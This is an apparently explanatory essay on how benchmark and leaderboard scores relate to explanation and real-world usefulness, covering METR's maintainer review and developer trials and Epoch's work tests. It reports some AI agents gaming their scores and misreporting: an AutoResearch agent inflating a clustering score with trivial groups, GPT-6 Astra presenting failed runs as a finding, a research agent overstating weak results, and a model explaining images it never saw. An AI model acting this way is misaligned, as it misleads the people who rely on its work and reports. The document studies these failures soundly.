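Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form, and variance is the error from estimating it on limited data. A scientist who wants to explain something tries above all to keep bias low. A forecaster cares only about the total error, and will accept a wrong model if it reduces variance more than it increases bias.

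Suppose each gram of fertiliser adds 0.5 cm to a plant's height, but a small experiment can estimate this effect only with a standard error of 0.7 cm. By a result that Shmueli cites, a model that leaves out fertiliser will then predict better on average for plants treated like those in the experiment, because the true effect is smaller than the error in estimating it. The model without fertiliser would tend to win a contest for the best predictions, but a gardener who took it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that fertiliser has no effect on height.

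Something similar happened in a real contest in 2006, when Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. One of the teams behind the winning entry found that information about actors and directors did not improve its best models, although it surely has something to do with why people like films. Blending many simple models worked better. Shmueli also mentions that sailors kept using Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, to navigate long after scientists had shown it to be wrong.

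Shmueli recommends treating predictive accuracy and explanatory power as two separate dimensions and reporting both. A leaderboard usually reports only the first.

Several models may tie for the highest accuracy. The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, imagines choosing the best five out of 30 variables for a simple equation. There are about 140,000 ways to choose them, and many of the resulting equations will usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each equation implies that a different set of variables matters. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. This is closely related to underspecification, where models with equal scores behave differently on new data, but the concern here is that the models would also lead a scientist to different conclusions.

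### Grading the explanations that systems give

When people say that a leaderboard leaves out explanation, they may mean that it doesn't show whether a system explains its answers well, or that it doesn't show whether the developers know why the score went up. These complaints are different, because a chatbot could give clear explanations even if its developers had improved it purely by trial and error.

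Some leaderboards have tried to score a system's explanations. In HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions, a system receives a question and text from ten Wikipedia articles. It has to answer the question and pick out the sentences that support the answer, which serve as its explanation. The leaderboard compares both with human choices and combines the results into a single score, joint F1, which rises when the system finds the right words and sentences and falls when it includes wrong ones.

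For example, one question is about the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. One sentence places the town in the Kalahari, and another gives the desert's area. A real system answered correctly, but as its explanation it picked the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. That explanation scores 0.5, but a reader couldn't use it to check the answer. A system that picked both necessary sentences and four irrelevant ones would also score 0.5, even though a reader could check its answer after some searching.

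In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested whether such scores agree with people's judgement. They took ten real systems from the leaderboard and built five artificial ones, such as a system with perfect answers and random supporting sentences. Seventy-five online workers, five per system, each rated one system on 25 questions. They judged whether each answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached its answer. They also rated the system's ease of use and the mental effort it took, and the researchers recorded how long they needed.

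Most of the correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The researchers also looked for groups of measures that rise and fall together. The automatic scores for answers fell into the same group as people's ratings of correctness, so those scores seem to measure roughly what they should. Joint F1 fell into a group with the other scores for supporting sentences and with none of the human ratings. The leaderboard was therefore a reasonable guide to which systems answered correctly, but a poor guide to which systems gave helpful explanations.

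Earlier work had found the same weakness in other tasks. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of explanations for answers about pictures, in which the best of ten automatic scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.29 on average. In another study, on explanations of statistical models, the best of 11 scores reached 0.39, while two kinds of human rating correlated with each other at 0.82. Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, found that automatic scoring underestimated explanations by up to 36% compared with expert judgement. The underestimate was larger for some models than for others, so automatic scoring could distort the models' ranking as well as their scores.

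On HotpotQA, the correlation between joint F1 and the human ratings also fell over time, from moderate to low and in some cases negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law. They may be right, but ten systems spread over several years are too few to be sure. The later systems may also have been more alike, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had optimised for the score.

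Asking people doesn't fully solve the problem either. The workers could judge only whether an explanation seemed good, not whether it described what the system had done. The text-only model that answered questions about X-rays in 2026, for example, wrote convincing explanations of pictures it had never received. People can also be wrong about what helps them. In an experiment from 2020 that Schuff and colleagues describe, users rated one decision aid as more helpful but made better decisions with another. A researcher would have to measure how well people do with an explanation to find out whether it is useful.

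### An AI agent with a number to raise

Now that AI agents run many of the experiments, it matters more whether developers know why a score rose. AutoResearch, a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses a language model to edit the code that trains another model, runs the edited code, and keeps the change if a chosen score improves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments run with this method over twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations.

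One of their two projects sorted millions of books into nested groups, like the sections and shelves of a bookshop. The main score measured how similar the books in each group were:

score = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1 is the average similarity within the broadest groups, and L2 and L3 are the averages at the next two levels down. A version engineers had tuned by hand scored 0.348. The agent raised this to 0.691 in the first phase. But it had found that allowing more groups raises the score automatically, because the books in smaller groups are more similar. At the deeper levels, many groups shrank to a single book, which is useless for browsing.

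The Amazon team calls this metric fixation, meaning that the agent pursues its score without asking whether the score is the right one. They tried three remedies:

- They reported **several measures** to the agent, including how well the groups matched genres and how large they were. It could take these into account, but it still had a single target to optimise.
- They **explained in its instructions** why each measure mattered for the later use of the groups.
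- **People reviewed the results** between runs, looked for gaming, and added competing criteria when they found it.

These reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre and group size at the same time. The team concluded that the targets conflict and that no amount of tuning would help, so a person designed a separate step to fix the groups afterwards. The failed experiments were useful for that decision and are decent evidence of a conflict, but they don't explain what causes it or what change to the method would remove it.

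The agent doesn't deserve all the blame, since the team had deliberately prevented it from changing the evaluation. Like the teachers in the multitask model, it was working towards a measure someone else had chosen. In the other project, an agent did valuable work that its score didn't reward. It noticed that the system covered only about 17% of the books and designed a fallback for the rest that increased coverage 5.8 times. Nobody had asked for this, although the agent had statistics that showed the gap.

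That second project also shows how hard it can be to say why a score rose. The score was the share of cases in which a customer's next purchase was among six suggested books, and it went up as the team added more helpers:

| Set-up | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers tuning by hand | 3.79% |
| One agent changing settings | 3.73% |
| One agent rewriting the code | 4.17% |
| With a second agent that fixes bugs first | 5.48% |
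| With a third agent that gives advice when progress stops | 6.90% |

(The last figure is from the best of 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%.)

Chandran and colleagues credit the helpers, with some direct evidence. After progress had stopped, the third agent advised that the problem lay in how the system represented its input, not in the model, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% within three experiments. But each set-up also built on earlier discoveries, so the score might have kept rising without a new helper. Testing this would have required repeating the work with and without each helper. A single experiment took 9 to 19 hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and they acknowledge that a proper randomised comparison wasn't feasible.

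### Optimisers and researchers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, examined how agents reach their scores. They gave seven leading models of mid-2026 the same 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a small model, and ran each model three times per task, 756 runs in all. Every task came with a working but poor starting version, an expert's solution and an automatic scorer. AI judges then assessed whether each model's best solution to each task took a new approach, and found that only three of the 252 did. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques, so Li and colleagues describe the agents as engineering optimisers rather than fully autonomous researchers.

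Novelty and understanding are different, because a lucky guess can be new and an engineer can know exactly why an old technique works. The study's other results show more about what a score leaves out. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal final scores, 0.663 and 0.652, and were equally good at finding promising directions early. But GPT-5.5 was better at turning its ideas into working code (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858). Their developers would need to fix different things, which they couldn't learn from the final scores.

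Li and colleagues also let agents reuse experience from one task on another. If an agent has worked out why something succeeded, we would expect its lessons to help on other tasks. Reusing experience this way raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score by 0.093 but lowered Gemini's by 0.017. Within a single task, experience usually helped the next attempt, though it sometimes preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent near a mediocre solution.

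All these tasks had an automatic scorer, which most research questions lack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, further credit for running experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as if for a major conference, giving overall marks of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

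The agent had done all the engineering without help, but it struggled to decide what would answer the question. It proposed hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after testing on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as real findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in a study's design, it usually added a caveat instead of designing a better study. It also ignored instructions such as the paper's length limit, and it stopped early with more than half of its model credit unspent.

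Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach after spending months on it. However, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may well do better.

Other researchers can sometimes work out why a result occurred by rerunning the experiment and changing one part at a time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

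Even the people in charge of AI-assisted research may lose track of what they are doing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it would stop until they can. The auditors would expect them to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly, but to explain the resulting model's behavior only as far as the field already can. This is a realistic standard, but people could meet it and still be unable to explain why a score rose.

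### When a computer has checked the proof

Mathematics is a hard case for anyone who thinks that explanation always matters. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true, provided the formal statement means what people think it means. As Ding and colleagues point out, nobody has to rely on an AI model's opinion of its own work. The checker's result is a better guide to whether a proof is correct than any leaderboard score is to what it measures. One might therefore expect mathematicians to lose interest in a proof once the checker has accepted it.

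Mathematicians with a correct proof would still have a reason to look for a better one, because two correct proofs can differ in how much they explain. Hitchcock and Woodward quote the philosopher Mark Steiner, who thought that an explanatory proof lets us see which property the result depends on and how the result changes if we replace one object with another.

One proof that √2 is not a fraction starts by supposing that it equals a/b, with a and b whole numbers, so that a² = 2b². Every prime appears an even number of times in the prime factorization of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in a² but an odd number of times in 2b², which is impossible. The same argument works for √3, using the prime 3. It fails for √4 because 4 contributes two 2s, which keeps the count even, and it should fail, since √4 is 2. The proof therefore shows that the result depends on whether the number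 under the root is a perfect square. A proof that treated √2 alone could be just as correct without showing this, and the proof checker Lean would accept both.

This isn't a causal explanation, because nobody can intervene on the number 2. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest it may be another kind of explanation, which still answers questions about what would happen if things were different.

The same applies to proofs that AI systems write. Suppose a system finds a faster way to plan delivery routes and writes a proof, hundreds of pages long, that the method always works. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted the proof, a delivery company can use the method without reading the proof.

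Researchers would still have good reasons to simplify and clarify the proof. A simpler version would be easier to teach and might show which steps carry over to a related problem. An AI system could also do the simplifying, and the work would still be worthwhile.

### When prediction is enough

There is a good case for caring less about explanation. A harbour master deciding when a ship can leave needs an accurate tide table but doesn't need to understand gravity. A bookseller may be satisfied with better recommendations without knowing why they are better. Insisting on an explanation could also lead people to choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand.

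Breiman goes further and argues that the best route to understanding is to get accurate predictions first and then try to find out why they work. In his example, the less interpretable of two models gave better information about hepatitis. The data came from 155 patients, 32 of whom died, so predicting that everyone would survive is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method that doctors find easy to interpret, was wrong 17.4% of the time and identified two of the 19 variables as the most important. Using only those two raised the error to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is almost impossible to read directly, was wrong only 12.3% of the time. It identified two other variables, and either of them alone gave an error of 14.3%.

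Accurate predictions can also help scientists judge their theories. If a black-box model predicts something much better than the best theory does, Shmueli notes, the theory must be missing something that researchers could find. If the two are close, the theory may have little room to improve. Leaderboards can therefore help researchers find things that need explaining.

But Breiman's example also shows a limit of prediction. The forest's two variables were so closely related that either could stand in for the other, and using both was no better than using one. To predict who will survive, a doctor can measure either. The choice could matter a great deal if the doctor wants to treat patients by changing one of them, because one might affect survival while the other only accompanies it, as a falling barometer accompanies rain. More accurate predictions on the same kind of records wouldn't show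 which variable affects survival, but a trial in which doctors changed one of them might.

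## From passing a test to being useful

A company that buys an AI system hopes it will improve something, such as how quickly its programmers fix bugs. A system's downstream consequence is what changes for people or organisations because somebody used it. A benchmark score measures only whether the system's output passes a test. For the company to benefit, a person responsible for the work must then accept the output, and using it must change an outcome.

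Passing the tests, being accepted into the project and being useful are separate steps, and each can fail on its own. A patch may pass every test, and the project's maintainer may still reject it because nobody else could understand the code. Another patch may pass the tests and go into the project, but fix a crash no user ever runs into. A patch that fails the tests may still be useful if it shows a programmer where the bug is.

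To know what changed because of a system, we have to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, define the usefulness (they call it utility) of a system for a particular person and goal as

utility = what the person can do after using the system − what the person could do before

They allow "before" to mean either the person's ability before she ever used the system or what she could do at the same moment without its help. Suppose a student solves six problems out of ten alone and nine with a chatbot, but a month later solves only five alone. The chatbot helped her solve three more problems while she was using it, but left her able to solve one fewer on her own.

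Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good scores did not translate into real usefulness. Because they were looking for such cases, their collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Estimating that requires following a benchmark's results through the later steps toward practical use.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

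The best evidence on whether maintainers would accept patches that pass a benchmark's tests comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In a March 2026 study, it recruited four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects, which programmers use for machine learning, documentation and testing. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 real bug reports. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed its tests.

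The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and decided whether to merge each one (add it to the project) or ask for changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

Whether to merge a patch is partly a matter of taste, so METR measured how often the maintainers would reject a patch that was good enough. It mixed in 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%.

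Even after this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 58% is therefore much higher than the share of bugs that these models could fix to the maintainers' satisfaction.

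The adjustment questionably assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches exactly as often as they rejected the human ones. The 68% baseline also comes from only 47 patches, which gives it a standard error of about 6.8 points that METR's calculation leaves out. If the real baseline were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and if it were 81%, the gap would grow to about 30. There was clearly a gap, but its size is less certain than the standard error of 2.7 suggests.

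METR also tried a more lenient standard. It asked the maintainers how close each patch was to one they would merge, and counted anything more than 80% of the way there as a success. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The gap for the AI patches hardly changed, so pickiness about final details doesn't seem to explain it.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Some patches broke other parts of the program. Others passed the tests without properly fixing the reported bug, which means the tests checked too little.

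These reasons can distinguish models with similar test results. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 tasks, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the two Claude models. The reasons also show progress that the merge rate doesn't reflect. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was only slightly higher. Many of its failures were less serious, however, because patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and were only untidy.

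If the gap were widening over time, test scores would exaggerate progress as well as ability. METR found only weak evidence that the gap is widening. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero.

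Some of the study's conditions favoured the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the models' patches and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which maintainers would usually insist on. But each model had only one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim the models lacked the ability to write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current systems.

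METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found good patches among them for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found many tests that reject correct solutions. But OpenAI had picked out tasks that a strong model kept failing, and the maintainers applied a stricter standard, since a patch that an unfair test rejected could still have been too messy to merge.

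METR's *Research Update* describes a smaller pilot from 2025, with longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, but when METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, they considered none ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make those four ready, while the original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average for the tasks in the pilot. These rough estimates suggest that a patch can save someone time even if it needs more work before merging.

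### Who does the checking?

Whether a patch saves time overall also depends on how long someone else spends checking it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had experience reviewing code. Benchmarks don't measure most of what these reviewers wanted from an AI-written patch. They wanted it to be limited in scope, with reasons that made sense for the project and evidence beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted a contributor who would answer questions, and someone who would take responsibility for the code after the merge.

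The reviewers objected to having to supply the missing explanation and checks themselves, not to AI patches as such. Rahman and colleagues call this burden "reviewability debt". The reviewers were describing their own behavior in a survey, and they may act differently with a real patch. But Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code.

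Here is an example with invented numbers. A contributor used to spend two hours writing a patch, and a maintainer spent half an hour reviewing it. With an AI agent, the contributor needs only ten minutes per patch, so he sends six instead of one. His work falls from two hours to one, but the maintainer's grows from half an hour to three hours, so their combined time rises from two and a half hours to four. The extra hour and a half may be well spent if all six patches matter to users, or wasted if only the first does.

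A measure that counts patches would show a sixfold improvement in either case. Even the share of patches the maintainer accepts could stay the same. To find the loss, someone would have to add up the hours everyone involved spent and judge what the extra patches were worth.

Projects have started to protect their reviewers with policies on AI contributions. Rahman and colleagues mention a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, 118 of which had such a policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted work and 74% required a human to be involved. A project that requires human involvement could accept a patch from a contributor who understands it but reject the same patch from one who doesn't.

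### Did the work take less time?

If AI helps programmers, they should finish their work sooner, and a randomised trial can test this. METR (2026) has run two such trials. In both, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Many people had expected a clear gain, because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown a little less surprising. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good example of a disappointing outcome despite an impressive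 score.

The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025 | Ten from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

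Both later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. METR still believes it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than the table shows. By late 2025, some developers had become so used to AI that they refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

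Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time for the first five by 60% and makes no difference to the other five, so the average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds four of those first five tasks from the trial, the average saving among the remaining six is only 10%. More tasks from the same developer would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it any closer to 30%.

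METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI.

Time is also only part of the outcome. Some developers said the quality of their work differed with AI, or that they wrote more or less documentation. Some had started choosing different kinds of task because AI was good at them. The trial records no benefit if a developer spends the same two hours on a task but ends up with better tests, and a large benefit if she spends half as long on a task she wouldn't have bothered with before.

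### Why the fuller measure is noisier

Trials like these measure something closer to what people care about, but much less precisely than a benchmark. For the 47 new developers, the confidence interval was 24 points wide. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified, from a single run of 500 tasks, has an interval about seven points wide. Since error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, METR would have needed roughly 12 times as many to match that. Each task takes a skilled person's time, whereas anyone with enough computing power can rerun the benchmark.

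People differ in how fast they work and how well they use AI, and the same person has good and bad days. These differences add noise even when a trial goes exactly to plan. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists some further ways in which such trials go wrong. Developers may update a model halfway through. People who are supposed to use AI may ignore it, and people who aren't supposed to may use it anyway. As a first approximation,

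measured effect = true effect × (share of the AI group that uses AI − share of the other group that uses AI)

If 80% of one group and 30% of the other use AI, the trial will measure half the true effect. To detect an effect half as large with the same reliability, researchers need about four times as many participants.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. An effect would then have to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. METR's 19% slowdown was only about two, so it would not have counted as established.

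The trials can still be a better guide than benchmarks because they are more complete measures, even though they are noisier. The interval from the early-2025 trial was wide, but all of it lay on the side of a slowdown. That was strong evidence against the idea that AI was making those developers much faster, which many would have concluded from the benchmark.

A more serious drawback is that trials are slow. METR started its second trial in August 2025 and published the first results from it in February 2026, when the models the developers had used were no longer the newest. Trial results for a current model will usually appear after its successor has come out.

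### Pupils and patients

Programmers can run tests to check whether a patch works. In teaching, a benchmark could check whether an explanation is correct and clear, but a good explanation is further from the result schools want than a passing test is from a working patch. Mondal and Bhardwaj report that systems that help students finish a task often fail to improve what those students remember later or can apply to new problems.

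Three hypothetical schools adopt the same AI tutor, which answers every question in a mathematics benchmark correctly and explains each step well. In the first school, teachers lead the sessions, and exam scores rise by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The second school lets pupils use the tutor when they like. Few ever open it, so their scores don't change.

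In the third school, pupils use the tutor constantly, but they let it do thinking they needed to practise themselves. When they sit an exam without it, their scores fall by 0.35 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

The tutor's benchmark score is the same in all three schools because it depends on the tutor's answers, not on what pupils do with them. Even a test that pupils took with the tutor's help would not reveal the harm in the third school, where the tutor might help them do very well on the test but teaches them badly.

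Hospitals have a similar problem with software that predicts illness. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a 2021 study of the Epic sepsis model, a widely used program that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had done well in internal tests, but in hospital use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

If 70 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, the program would raise about 180 alerts and catch 23 of the 70 cases, so only about one alert in eight would be right. Staff would have to look into about 157 false alarms and might start to ignore the alerts altogether.

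Even these figures don't show whether the program helped patients. If doctors had already started treating the 23 patients before the alerts arrived, the program made no difference to them. But if it drew attention to even a few patients whom everyone had overlooked, it may have saved lives despite its poor accuracy. To find out, a hospital would have to compare what happens to patients with and without the program, ideally by switching it on in randomly chosen wards. The sepsis model is far simpler than a modern language model, but a hospital would need the same comparison to evaluate a language model used for the same purpose.

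### Benchmarks built from real jobs

Few buyers can run a trial for every model they consider. Some benchmarks therefore use tasks meant to be closer to real work, but keep the set of tasks fixed so that evaluators can compare new models quickly.

OpenAI's GDPval uses human judges instead of automatic tests. Professor Ethan Mollick describes the method in his One Useful Thing essay *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. Experts from various industries write tasks like those in their own work, and AI systems and other experts carry them out. A third group of experts spends about an hour grading each task, without knowing which results came from an AI.

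In the first results, from 2025, the human experts won narrowly. The AI systems lost mainly because they formatted their work badly or didn't follow instructions exactly, and less because of factual errors. A test that checked only the facts would have missed these problems, but a client who asked for a ten-slide presentation and received 14 crowded slides would notice. Mollick expected the next generation of models to win on average, but said this still wouldn't make them ready to replace people, because a job consists of many different tasks. His own includes teaching, research and supporting students.

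At an hour per answer, grading ten systems on 500 tasks this way would take one expert 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra. That is a sign of progress, but a buyer can't tell from the gain alone whether the work is good enough to send to a client, and outsiders can't run the test themselves.

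The marking rule matters as much as the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark of professional work, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That score includes partial credit for unfinished or flawed assignments. It also covers all 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable, which makes the comparison slightly uneven. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, is much stricter. Work must meet every requirement to pass, and work with a serious factual error, such as an invented court case, scores zero. This is closer to how a law firm would treat the document. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable on this benchmark. The two tests cover different work, so stricter marking may not be the whole reason for the larger lead.

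The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier attempt, in which one researcher gave AI agents some of his regular tasks and they failed all of them. Epoch then expanded this into a test of six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, Epoch listed what it would expect from an employee and checked how many of those requirements the model's work met.

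The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements.

A single mistake can spoil a task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Most of the experiment may have been sound, but anyone who trusted the conclusion would have been misled. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still drew a cluttered chart, while Epoch's own designer produced a simple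 one.

By November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the top of Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither met the standard for employees, nor did the other four models tested.

This test is demanding but small. Each of its 11 tasks makes up about nine points of the average, and a single research organisation sets the standard. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task makes sense if the aim is to find out what models still can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work.

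The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had done for pay. A reader's comment below Hong and colleagues' article gives early results for 240 projects. The best AI agent completed 2.5% of them, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures were work below a professional standard, and about a third were incomplete or unusable files. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models. They do show how low a score can be when a client has to accept the whole project, even while the same generation of models was solving most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

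Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks of economic value in February 2026. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, they expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with economic usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole job. In the benchmark tasks, someone has already collected the files and written the instructions, while in an office, working out what the client wants may be half the work.

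Users can also dislike a model that does well on these tests. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi reports that most of the feedback he saw on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, based on people who chose to share their opinions, so it may not reflect ordinary users' experience. If he is right about the graders, benchmarks that use AI to mark professional work will overrate this model in particular.

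### When the score is too low

Most of the evidence so far suggests that scores exaggerate usefulness. They can also understate it, because people don't use AI systems the way benchmarks test them.

People can give a model feedback, which a benchmark that allows only one attempt leaves out. Suppose a maintainer would accept 40% of a model's first attempts, and each round of comments fixes half of the remaining patches. She would accept 70% after one round and 85% after two, but the benchmark score would still be 40%. The comments take time, so the model may be less useful than one that gets 85% right immediately, but it is much more useful than you would expect from the 40% score. METR points out that its maintainer study has the same limitation.

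Users also choose what to delegate. A model that always succeeded at small repairs and always failed at redesigning a program would score 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both. A programmer who knows which tasks it can do would give it the small repairs and do the redesigns herself, so nearly everything she delegated would succeed. The developers who told METR that they were choosing tasks to suit AI were doing something similar. Their choices made the trial harder to interpret, but were a sensible way to get work done.

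A small rise in a score can also bring a large rise in usefulness if every part of the work has to be right. Suppose an assignment has ten requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99%, it will do so about 90% of the time. A score that gives credit for each requirement would rise by only four points, while the share of assignments that need no correction would rise by 30 points. Hong and colleagues expect something similar in the economy, as models reach the standard for one task after another and people hand those tasks over to them.

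How much people benefit from this hidden usefulness depends on whether they can recognise a bad result. A programmer can run the code and soon learn which repairs to delegate. A designer can see at a glance that a chart is cluttered. A pupil is much less able to spot an AI tutor's mistakes, because she is still learning the subject.

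## Whether many scores together give a complete picture

If one score leaves out security, consistency and the quality of explanations, evaluators can measure those as well. They can then publish a profile, which keeps the scores separate, or an index, which combines them into one number.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a well-known set of benchmarks from Stanford, tests models on the same tasks in a standard way and reports a score for each task. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) uses two versions: HELM Capabilities, with five difficult tasks, and HELM Lite, with ten tasks, including question answering, reasoning and translation. Someone who needs a model for translation can look at the translation score and ignore the rest.

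A profile of scores doesn't always show which model is better. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 60 and 85. A leads by 75 to 72.5 if both skills count equally, but B leads by 75 to 72 if writing counts for 60%. Anyone who combines the scores into one index has to choose weights for everyone who uses it, or find a reason why the choice doesn't matter much.

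### One scale for 38 benchmarks

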